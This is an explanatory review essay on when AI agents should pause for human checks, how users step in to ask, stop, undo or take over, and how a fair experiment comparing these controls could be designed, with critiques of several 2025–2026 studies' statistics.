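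The experiment probably overstates the average saving. It compared only runs that contained an error, as each person's one error-free run had no matching run to compare it with. But the success rates used in the researchers' model imply that about a third of runs would be error-free, and extra checks only add time to those. If they added as much time as they did in runs with late errors, the average saving would drop to perhaps 8 or 9%. However, the model also implies that first mistakes occur early more often than late, which favours intermediate checks.

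The Overcooked result is also less reliable than it looks. The statistical test implies that it included pairs of runs from 41 people, but the published averages for each domain and for all three combined are consistent with each other only if the number was about 23.

A simulated agent was useful here because it worked at the same pace and made the same mistakes under both schedules. It also meant that the scheduler could use the agent's true success rates, because the researchers had set them. With a real agent, a company would have to estimate these rates from logs or benchmarks, and if the estimates were too high, the agent would stop too rarely. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimates as the agent succeeds or fails, but they didn't test this.

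Participants tried only one alternative to the schedule, checking at the end, so the experiment shows that checking along the way is better than waiting until the end, but not that these were the best moments to check. In a simulation, the schedule did only slightly better than the best policy of randomly placed checks, which used the same number of checks. The number of checks may therefore matter more than their exact position, at least when every step is equally likely to fail.

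The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they look at it, and that confirming one step clears all the earlier ones. If the woman looks at the calendar after step 4 and misses the wrong date, she won't search the first four steps again. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of silent faults, so a checkpoint could easily give false reassurance.

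Finally, participants in the experiment spent 78% of the time looking at a loading screen while the agent worked. At home, the woman would do something else. If she takes ten minutes to notice a message, each checkpoint delays the booking by ten minutes, far more than the 36 seconds saved. *LHAW* (2026), which studies how agents handle incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the wait for an answer, and the loss of confidence when an agent asks too much. It proposes that an agent should ask when the value of the information outweighs all three combined. A schedule based only on time doesn't account for all of them.

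Timing matters for questions about incomplete instructions too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), researchers at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers supplied missing information at set points in more than 6,000 runs. The value of that information changed over the course of a run in fairly similar ways across models, which suggests that the best moment to ask depends largely on the task. In another 300 sessions, the agents chose when to ask, and no model asked at the best time. The models ranged from asking too much in 52% of sessions to never asking.

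### Predicting when someone will step in

An agent could learn when people tend to step in, instead of calculating when a check would save time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* tried this with CowCorpus, its recordings of 20 people using a web agent.

At each step, their model receives the actions taken so far, a screenshot, a text outline of the page and the agent's proposed action. It then chooses whether to ask the user or let the agent continue. The correct answer is "ask" if the person stepped in at that point in the recording, and "continue" otherwise. The researchers trained two open models, Gemma (27 billion parameters) and LLaVA (8 billion), on some of the runs and tested them on others. They left out the hands-off users, so the models could not learn from people who prefer to be left alone.

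People stepped in at only about one step in seven, which makes accuracy a misleading measure. A program that always answers "continue" is right 85.3% of the time. The table therefore also shows the F1 score, which combines the share of interventions that a model catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The counts in the table are derived from the published rates, which imply that the test had 251 steps, with an intervention at 37 of them.

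| Model | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "continue" | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "ask" | 37 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 0.681 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 0.681 | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemma after training | 8 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma caught eight of the 37 interventions and raised eight false alarms, so it was exactly as accurate as a program that never asks. Half of its alarms were right, a far better rate than Claude's or Gemini's. But it missed 29 interventions, so a user who relied on it would still have to watch the screen.

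The CowCorpus paper reports an improvement of "61.4–63.4%" in accuracy. These figures are percentage points, and they compare the trained models with the same models before training. Before training, the models did much worse than a program that always says "continue". The untrained Gemma would have asked at almost every step, and most of its improvement came from learning to ask less often.

The trained Gemma didn't always have the highest F1 either. When the researchers gave Gemini two examples and let it reason before answering, its F1 rose to 0.318, higher than Gemma's, although it also raised 74 false alarms. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

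The researchers also trained separate versions of LLaVA for three of the four styles of user. Each version generally did best on its own group, but the version trained on hands-on users did better on the takeover group than that group's own version, probably because takeover users had provided so few examples.

### What does the timing score measure?

An alarm one step early may still be useful, but accuracy and F1 count it as simply wrong. The CowCorpus researchers therefore devised the Perfect Timing Score, which is meant to give more credit to alarms close to the real intervention. For each intervention, the printed formula is

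score = σ(*h* − 0.2 Σ *d*²) / σ(1).

Here *h* is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each *d* is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the real intervention. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

The printed formula doesn't produce the published results. A model that never asks has *h* = 0 and no false alarms, so the formula gives it σ(0) / σ(1) = 0.5 / 0.731, or about 0.68, but the paper reports zero. With 0.68, it would easily outscore every model in the table. It would even outscore a model that asks at the right step after one false alarm three steps earlier, which would get 0.42.

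The researchers presumably used an additional rule, such as giving zero for every missed intervention, but the appendix only covers other values for the 0.2 and gives no other formula. Until they publish the rule, nobody can recompute the scores from the paper.

The trained Gemma scored 0.303 and Claude 0.293, but this lead means little because Claude's score varied far more with the prompt. It fell to 0.164 when Claude reasoned first and to 0.149 when it saw two examples.

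### Trying the predictions on live websites

The CowCorpus researchers then built the predictions into PlowPilot, a new version of the CowPilot browser extension. Both versions use the same agent, but CowPilot highlights each proposed action for the user's approval, while PlowPilot prompts the user only when the model predicts they are likely to step in.

The researchers report in their summary that users rated PlowPilot 36.8% more useful, but their account of the test gives an average improvement of 26.5% over six questions. That account covers only four people, all from the first study, and compares their ratings of PlowPilot with their earlier ratings of CowPilot. They gave PlowPilot 5.75 out of 7 for not interrupting them unnecessarily.

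This is encouraging but weak evidence. All 20 original participants were invited back, and the four who accepted may have liked the first version more than the rest did. All four used CowPilot first, and no comparison group used CowPilot twice, so the higher ratings may also reflect practice or novelty. The percentages make the change look more exact than it is, because a one-point rise on the seven-point scale counts as 50% from 2 to 3 but 20% from 5 to 6.

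Even if the improvement is real, the predictions may not have caused it. PlowPilot prompts people much less often than CowPilot, and that alone might have pleased them just as much. A better test would randomly assign people to CowPilot, PlowPilot, or a version that prompts as often as PlowPilot but at random moments. If PlowPilot did no better than the random version, the benefit would come from prompting people less often.

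### Saving time or matching a wish

The checkpoint model and the prediction model can lead to opposite recommendations. Some participants in the checkpoint study considered shopping trivial and wanted few checks, but the simulated agent made more mistakes per step in shopping than in the other two domains. The checkpoint model therefore scheduled frequent checks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these may annoy people. An agent that matched people's wishes would have interrupted them less and let more mistakes through.

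An agent that learns from past interventions also learns from the times when people failed to notice a mistake. If the users in its training data overlooked wrong dates, the correct prediction at those steps was "continue". Even an agent that predicted the woman's behaviour perfectly would then not alert her when it chose the wrong Friday, which was when she most needed to step in.

People could instead tell the agent when to stop. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long projects, participants wrote extensive conditions for when an AI should check in with them, partly to slow it down so that they could keep up. Such conditions can cover wishes that don't appear in any log, but people have to foresee what they will care about. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than those who approved everything one by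 one.

Saving time is also too narrow a goal when an action affects someone else. Suppose the agent writes the email to the friend correctly 99% of the time and can write another in a few seconds. Under the checkpoint model, there is then hardly any reason to stop before sending it. Yet 18 of the 20 students who used OpenClaw wanted a preview of the email to their professor. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could count money, emotional burden and risk as well as time, and could require a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. For the weekend trip, the agent would then stop before the payment at step 11, even if the schedule already included a stop after the date.

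## How could one study compare all four forms fairly?

No published study found so far offers explanation requests, interruption, reversal and direct contact together. Most studies give people only one or two ways back into a task, so when someone presses stop, it is unclear whether they would rather have asked a question or undone the last step. Existing products don't allow this comparison either. In the incidents Wang and colleagues collected, the only way to limit an agent was usually to remove the whole feature, as when the software company Figma disabled its Make Design tool.

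Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, came closest with TaskVM, a control panel that shows what the user wants, what must stay unchanged and what the applications currently display. Its four basic controls are pausing, editing a detail, editing the goal and rolling back, which leaves out asking why and doing a step by hand.

The 37 participants supervised an agent through TaskVM and through a chat window. Eleven of them rolled back work with TaskVM, 17 times in all, while two did so with the chat, four times in all. People evidently use a clear rollback control when they have one, but this doesn't show that they prefer it to stopping the agent, because every task required them to pause, edit and resume. Participants were also asked to undo work in two tasks, although 13 of the 17 TaskVM rollbacks happened in other tasks.

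### Ten trips each for forty people

This hypothetical experiment combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately. Forty people each supervise ten runs of an agent that books weekend trips. Each run has 12 steps and a written brief with the city, dates and budget, so the researchers know what a correct booking looks like. The agent follows a script, as in the TaskVM study, where both interfaces replayed the same recorded steps with the same errors at the same moments.

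Six of the ten runs contain no mistakes. In each of the other four, the agent makes one mistake with the hotel, such as choosing the wrong week. Three things about the mistake vary at random.

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A warning says that the booking differs from the brief | The same mistake appears without a warning |
| Next step | The agent reserves the room with free cancellation | The agent pays a non-refundable deposit |
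| Timing | The agent books the hotel before the flight and makes the mistake at step 4 | It books the flight first and makes the mistake at step 8 |

This gives eight combinations. Each person gets four of them, chosen so that every version in the table occurs twice. Across 40 people, there are 160 faulty runs, or 20 for each combination.

Changing the order of the bookings moves the mistake without changing how much damage it does. If the agent chose the wrong flight date early, the hotel booking would be wrong too, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of a bigger problem. A late mistake still leaves less time to react, so they should compare only what people do in the four steps after each mistake.

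*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separated visibility from timing in a similar way, but tested language-model agents instead of people. Tools either timed out or returned a plausible wrong value, typically at the same step. The agents treated about 92% of the timeouts as a problem, but only 59% of the wrong values. However, a timeout and a wrong value are different faults, while here the mistake is the same and only the warning changes.

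The researchers need to record both when the mistake happens and when the first sign of it appears. In a case from *Failure as a Process* (2026), a coding agent failed to enter the right folder at step 2, but the first error message came at step 23. A user who stopped the agent at step 23 would have reacted immediately to the message, but 21 steps after the mistake.

Fault-free runs show how often people step in when nothing is wrong. These runs should also include non-refundable deposits, or participants would learn to treat a deposit as a sign of a fault. The order of the runs also has to vary, because a fault in one run may affect how people supervise the next. Desai and colleagues found that a robot's unreliability damaged trust more when it came earlier, according to *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021).

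A pilot should check that people can succeed in every version. In the TaskVM study, 18 people had made the right correction by the end of the task only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people would have succeeded with both. Yang, Pu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened, but people who are good at correcting an agent should tend to succeed with both. It seems more likely that the pattern came from how tasks were paired with interfaces or the order in which people used the interfaces.

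### Four controls within equal reach

The screen has four buttons of the same size: "Ask", "Stop", "Undo" and "Handle it directly". The order varies between people but doesn't change for any one person. Everyone practises with all four before the first run. "Handle it directly" opens the booking page for editing and a chat with a hotel clerk, played by a researcher, so people can either take over or reach a human. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) used a simpler version of this choice, in which people could perform an operation themselves in the interface or hand it to the agent.

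Each button must also behave predictably. "Ask" gives a short, true answer while the agent carries on. "Stop" always takes effect before the next step. "Undo" reverses the last step if possible and otherwise reports what can't be recovered. Participants will sometimes ask for things the script doesn't cover. When this happened in the TaskVM study, an operator steered the participant back to the script and the researchers marked the event. This study should analyze those requests separately, since they may reveal things participants want that the four buttons don't offer.

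Even when buttons are equally easy to reach, people can fear the consequences of some more than others. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), many users of an ordinary spreadsheet agent were reluctant to send corrections because they thought the agent might redo everything and break the spreadsheet. Similarly, participants who expect a stopped agent to start again from step 1 may avoid "Stop" even when they want to interrupt. The practice runs should therefore show them that the agent keeps the finished work when stopped.

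### What do people use when a control is missing?

Each participant has all four buttons for five runs in a row and only three for the other five. The study randomizes which button is missing and whether the three-button runs come first.

Economists use the same idea to find out which products compete. Conlon and Mortimer (2019), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, removed snacks from vending machines and tracked what customers bought instead. The diversion ratio is the share of a product's buyers who switch to a particular alternative. Some customers buy nothing, and the equivalent for agents is the most important case, because someone who would have stepped in no longer does.

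Suppose the first acts in 100 faulty runs with each menu are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| First act | All four buttons | No "Undo" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Stop | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Undo | 15 | – | −15 |
| Handle it directly | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Nothing | 50 | 54 | +4 |

Of the 15 people who would have used "Undo", a net six stop the agent instead, so the diversion ratio from undoing to stopping is 40%. Four do nothing. An ordinary log would show only a 30% rise in interruptions.

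Estimating these movements from the first column alone would take less data, but it would mean assuming that people spread over the remaining options in proportion to their popularity. That method would predict that nearly nine of the 15 do nothing. Conlon and Mortimer found the same kind of error with cereals and cars, where a simple model based on this assumption overstated how many customers would leave the market and understated how many would switch to the closest substitute.

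Conlon and Mortimer also required that removing a product could not increase total sales. The researchers should test whether the same holds when they remove a way of stepping in, because a missing "Undo" might make people nervous enough to step in more often.

After the ten runs, participants could choose two buttons to keep for one more run. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) used a similar method in a game. People played three rounds with each of three kinds of AI partner, then picked one for the last round. Participants would be choosing from experience, but their choice would show which buttons they want available, which may not be the ones they use most.

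### Putting a price on stepping in

A separate group of participants could have all four buttons but sometimes have to wait for one to work. Each button would show its delay beforehand, for example 0, 5, 15 or 25 seconds. If 20% of people ask a question when the answer is immediate and 18% still ask when it takes 25 seconds, most of them want the answer quite badly. A drop to 3% would mean that most were only mildly curious.

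Psychologists already measure interest in information by whether people will wait for it. In *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, people could either wait between 5 and 25 seconds for the answer to a trivia question or skip it. *Curiosity or savouring?* used the same measure for interest in outcomes that people could not act on. A user may likewise wait for an agent's explanation without intending to act on it.

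The agent has to freeze during the delay so that a slow "Stop" button only takes up participants' time and doesn't also risk letting a payment through. Participants also need to be free to leave when they finish, because waiting matters little if they have to stay for the full hour anyway.

Even a short delay can affect how much people plan, as well as how often they use "Undo". In O'Hara and Payne's *Planning and the user interface* (1999), people planned more and solved a puzzle in fewer moves when moves were harder to undo. If "Undo" is slow, participants may check the hotel dates before the agent commits to them, so the researchers should also look at what people do before the mistake.

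Longer delays are harder to interpret. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, locked some people out of a computer between attempts at a planning problem. Those locked out for five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute lockout was disruptive.

Delaying a button measures something slightly different from removing it, because a delay mainly discourages the people who cared least about the button, while removal affects everyone who would have used it. In Conlon and Mortimer's car data, estimates based on small price rises differed from those based on removing a model by 40% on average, but by only 13% for the closest substitute.

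### Recording the order and asking about the wish

People often step in more than once, so the software should record each act with its time, the agent's current step and what was on the screen. For example, the sequence "ask, stop, undo" could mean that someone asked about the hotel dates, stopped the agent and released the room. A count would show one act of each kind but not how they were connected.

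Dissanayake and colleagues built such a chronological record by combining messages, edits and test runs. The three kinds of pushback that Baumann and colleagues distinguish would be a good start for classifying typed messages. One of their users stopped an agent that was running installation commands instead of editing a file, then repeated the original request word for word. The repeated request shows that the user still wanted the same thing, which a record of the stop alone would not show.

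If people often stop the agent after asking it a question, the answer may have revealed the mistake, or they may already have been suspicious when they asked. The researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving some participants an answer that includes the hotel dates and others an equally long answer about the price. If more participants stop the agent after seeing the dates, what the answer said made the difference.

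To record wishes that people didn't act on, the researchers should ask after the run, "Was there a moment when you wanted something to be different?" Asking during the run could prompt new wishes. Mittal and colleagues asked people to describe "any immediate actions" they had taken to recover from a failure. That wording doesn't suggest a particular control, but it does tell people that something failed. After answering the open question, participants could watch a recording of the run and mark the moment they meant.

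A bet can measure doubt without any mention of mistakes or stepping in. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one in an online experiment, where people bet money on either the robot or a coin toss after each video. In a study comparing the four forms, participants could bet on whether the agent will get the next trip right. The bet measures confidence in the agent, so it would miss someone who trusts the agent but wants to choose the hotel personally.

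Even questions asked between runs can make people more watchful in the next run. Half of the participants should get no questions until the end of the study, so researchers can check whether the questions changed how often people step in.

### Why raw counts can mislead

Suppose the researchers record the first thing each person does in 100 runs. At step 1, 10 people ask for an explanation and 10 stop the agent. At step 2, 8 ask for an explanation and 16 stop the agent.

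| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which nobody has stepped in yet | 100 | 80 |
| First act is an explanation request | 10 | 8 |
| First act is a stop | 10 | 16 |
| Requests per undisturbed run | 10% | 10% |
| Stops per undisturbed run | 10% | 20% |

The rate of requests stays at 10%, while the rate of stops doubles. The number of requests falls from ten to eight only because fewer undisturbed runs are left.

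Statisticians call events like these competing risks, because only one of them can happen first. In medicine, for example, a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains that anyone who has had either event leaves the group still at risk. The cause-specific hazard is the share of this group that has a particular event next. When time is divided into steps, this hazard is a probability, like the 10% and 20% in the table.

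The hazard doesn't show how often a person's first intervention in a run is a question. If, at each of ten steps, people asked a question in 10% of the runs where they hadn't yet intervened and stopped the agent in 20%, a question would come first in about 32% of all runs. Treating the stopped runs as if researchers had lost track of them would give 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* warns against this kind of overestimate.

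The 65% estimates how many people would ask without the option to stop the agent, but only if those who stop it are as inclined to ask as everyone else. The runs without a "Stop" button test that assumption directly.

Rates per step also matter when runs differ in length, as with the longer turns of experienced Claude Code users. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers stopped 39% of an agent's responses with more than three actions, but only 9% of shorter ones. The paper attributes the difference to unease about large numbers of changes, but a constant chance of being stopped, about 4.6% per action, would produce both figures if the shorter responses averaged two actions and the longer ones ten or eleven.

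Questions don't end a run, so the researchers can separately count what people do after asking. They can then compare the rate of stops after a question with the rate in runs where nobody has asked one.

### How much do 400 runs tell?

Forty people with ten runs each make 400 runs, but some people step in constantly and others hardly ever. Once the researchers have seen someone ignore the agent nine times, a tenth run adds little. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for the same problem with students in one seminar group:

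design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1).

Here *m* is the number of runs per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs from different people) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 400 runs provide about as much information about the average rate of stepping in as 108 independent runs (400 / 3.7).

| People | Runs each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
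|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 119 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 216 |

Doubling the number of runs per person therefore helps much less than doubling the number of people. This is less of a problem for comparisons within the same person, such as between visible and silent faults, because a person's general tendency to step in affects both conditions.

Forty people would still be too few to show what people do when a button is missing. Only ten of them would lose "Undo", and each would see two faulty runs without it. If people normally undo 15% of faulty runs, they would have undone only about three of these 20, and the researchers would have to work out what people did instead from those three. A real study would need several hundred participants, or would have to remove only one of the buttons.

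### What the laboratory leaves out

Researchers can take the cost of a wrong booking out of a participant's bonus, but losing $2 is not comparable to losing a weekend with a friend. Participants also didn't choose the trip, so they have few preferences beyond those in the brief. Researchers would therefore learn little about people who step in because they have changed their minds.

Long runs are difficult because ten runs of 20 minutes each would take more than three hours. But shorter runs are easier to watch from start to finish, which probably makes people look more attentive than they are at home.

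Habituation, the gradual loss of attention to something familiar, may take weeks. Ten runs with four faults won't build enough trust for people to stop checking. With one fault in 50 runs, people might relax, but each participant would provide very little evidence about faults.

People also do other things while an agent works. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent was running. In a laboratory, researchers can give participants a second task and pay them for it, but participants still know that the researchers are studying how they supervise the agent. Pu and colleagues point out that many oversight tools assume people have the time and motivation for a proper inspection, although users often have only a short wait of unknown length.

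### A randomised trial inside a product

A company could test some of these questions with people who already use its agent. It might randomly show some users an "Ask" button beside the agent's work and leave it in a menu for others, or vary whether a summary of the dates appears before payment. The tasks, money and distractions would be real, and the trial could run long enough for people to get used to the agent.

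Users should agree to take part beforehand, know what the company records and be able to leave without losing access to the product. They don't have to know which version they are using at any given time. In the field trial of *Time2Stop* (2024), a system that helps people cut down on smartphone use, participants learned only afterwards which version had been running on which days. People who volunteer may supervise their agents differently from those who refuse, so the results would apply most directly to volunteers.

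The trial should add controls or move less urgent ones, but never remove or delay "Stop" when money or other people are involved. It also shouldn't plant faults with real consequences, because a hotel that receives a false booking hasn't agreed to take part, even if the user has. The company could instead plant a wrong date in a draft that cannot be sent or paid for, and tell the user straight afterwards. An independent monitor should be able to end the trial if one version leads to more losses, and the company should refund any losses the trial causes.

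Without planted faults, researchers need another way to find out when people should have stepped in. They could ask participants for permission to check a random sample of finished runs against the original requests. The sample has to include runs in which nobody stepped in, because mistakes that everyone missed can only be found there.
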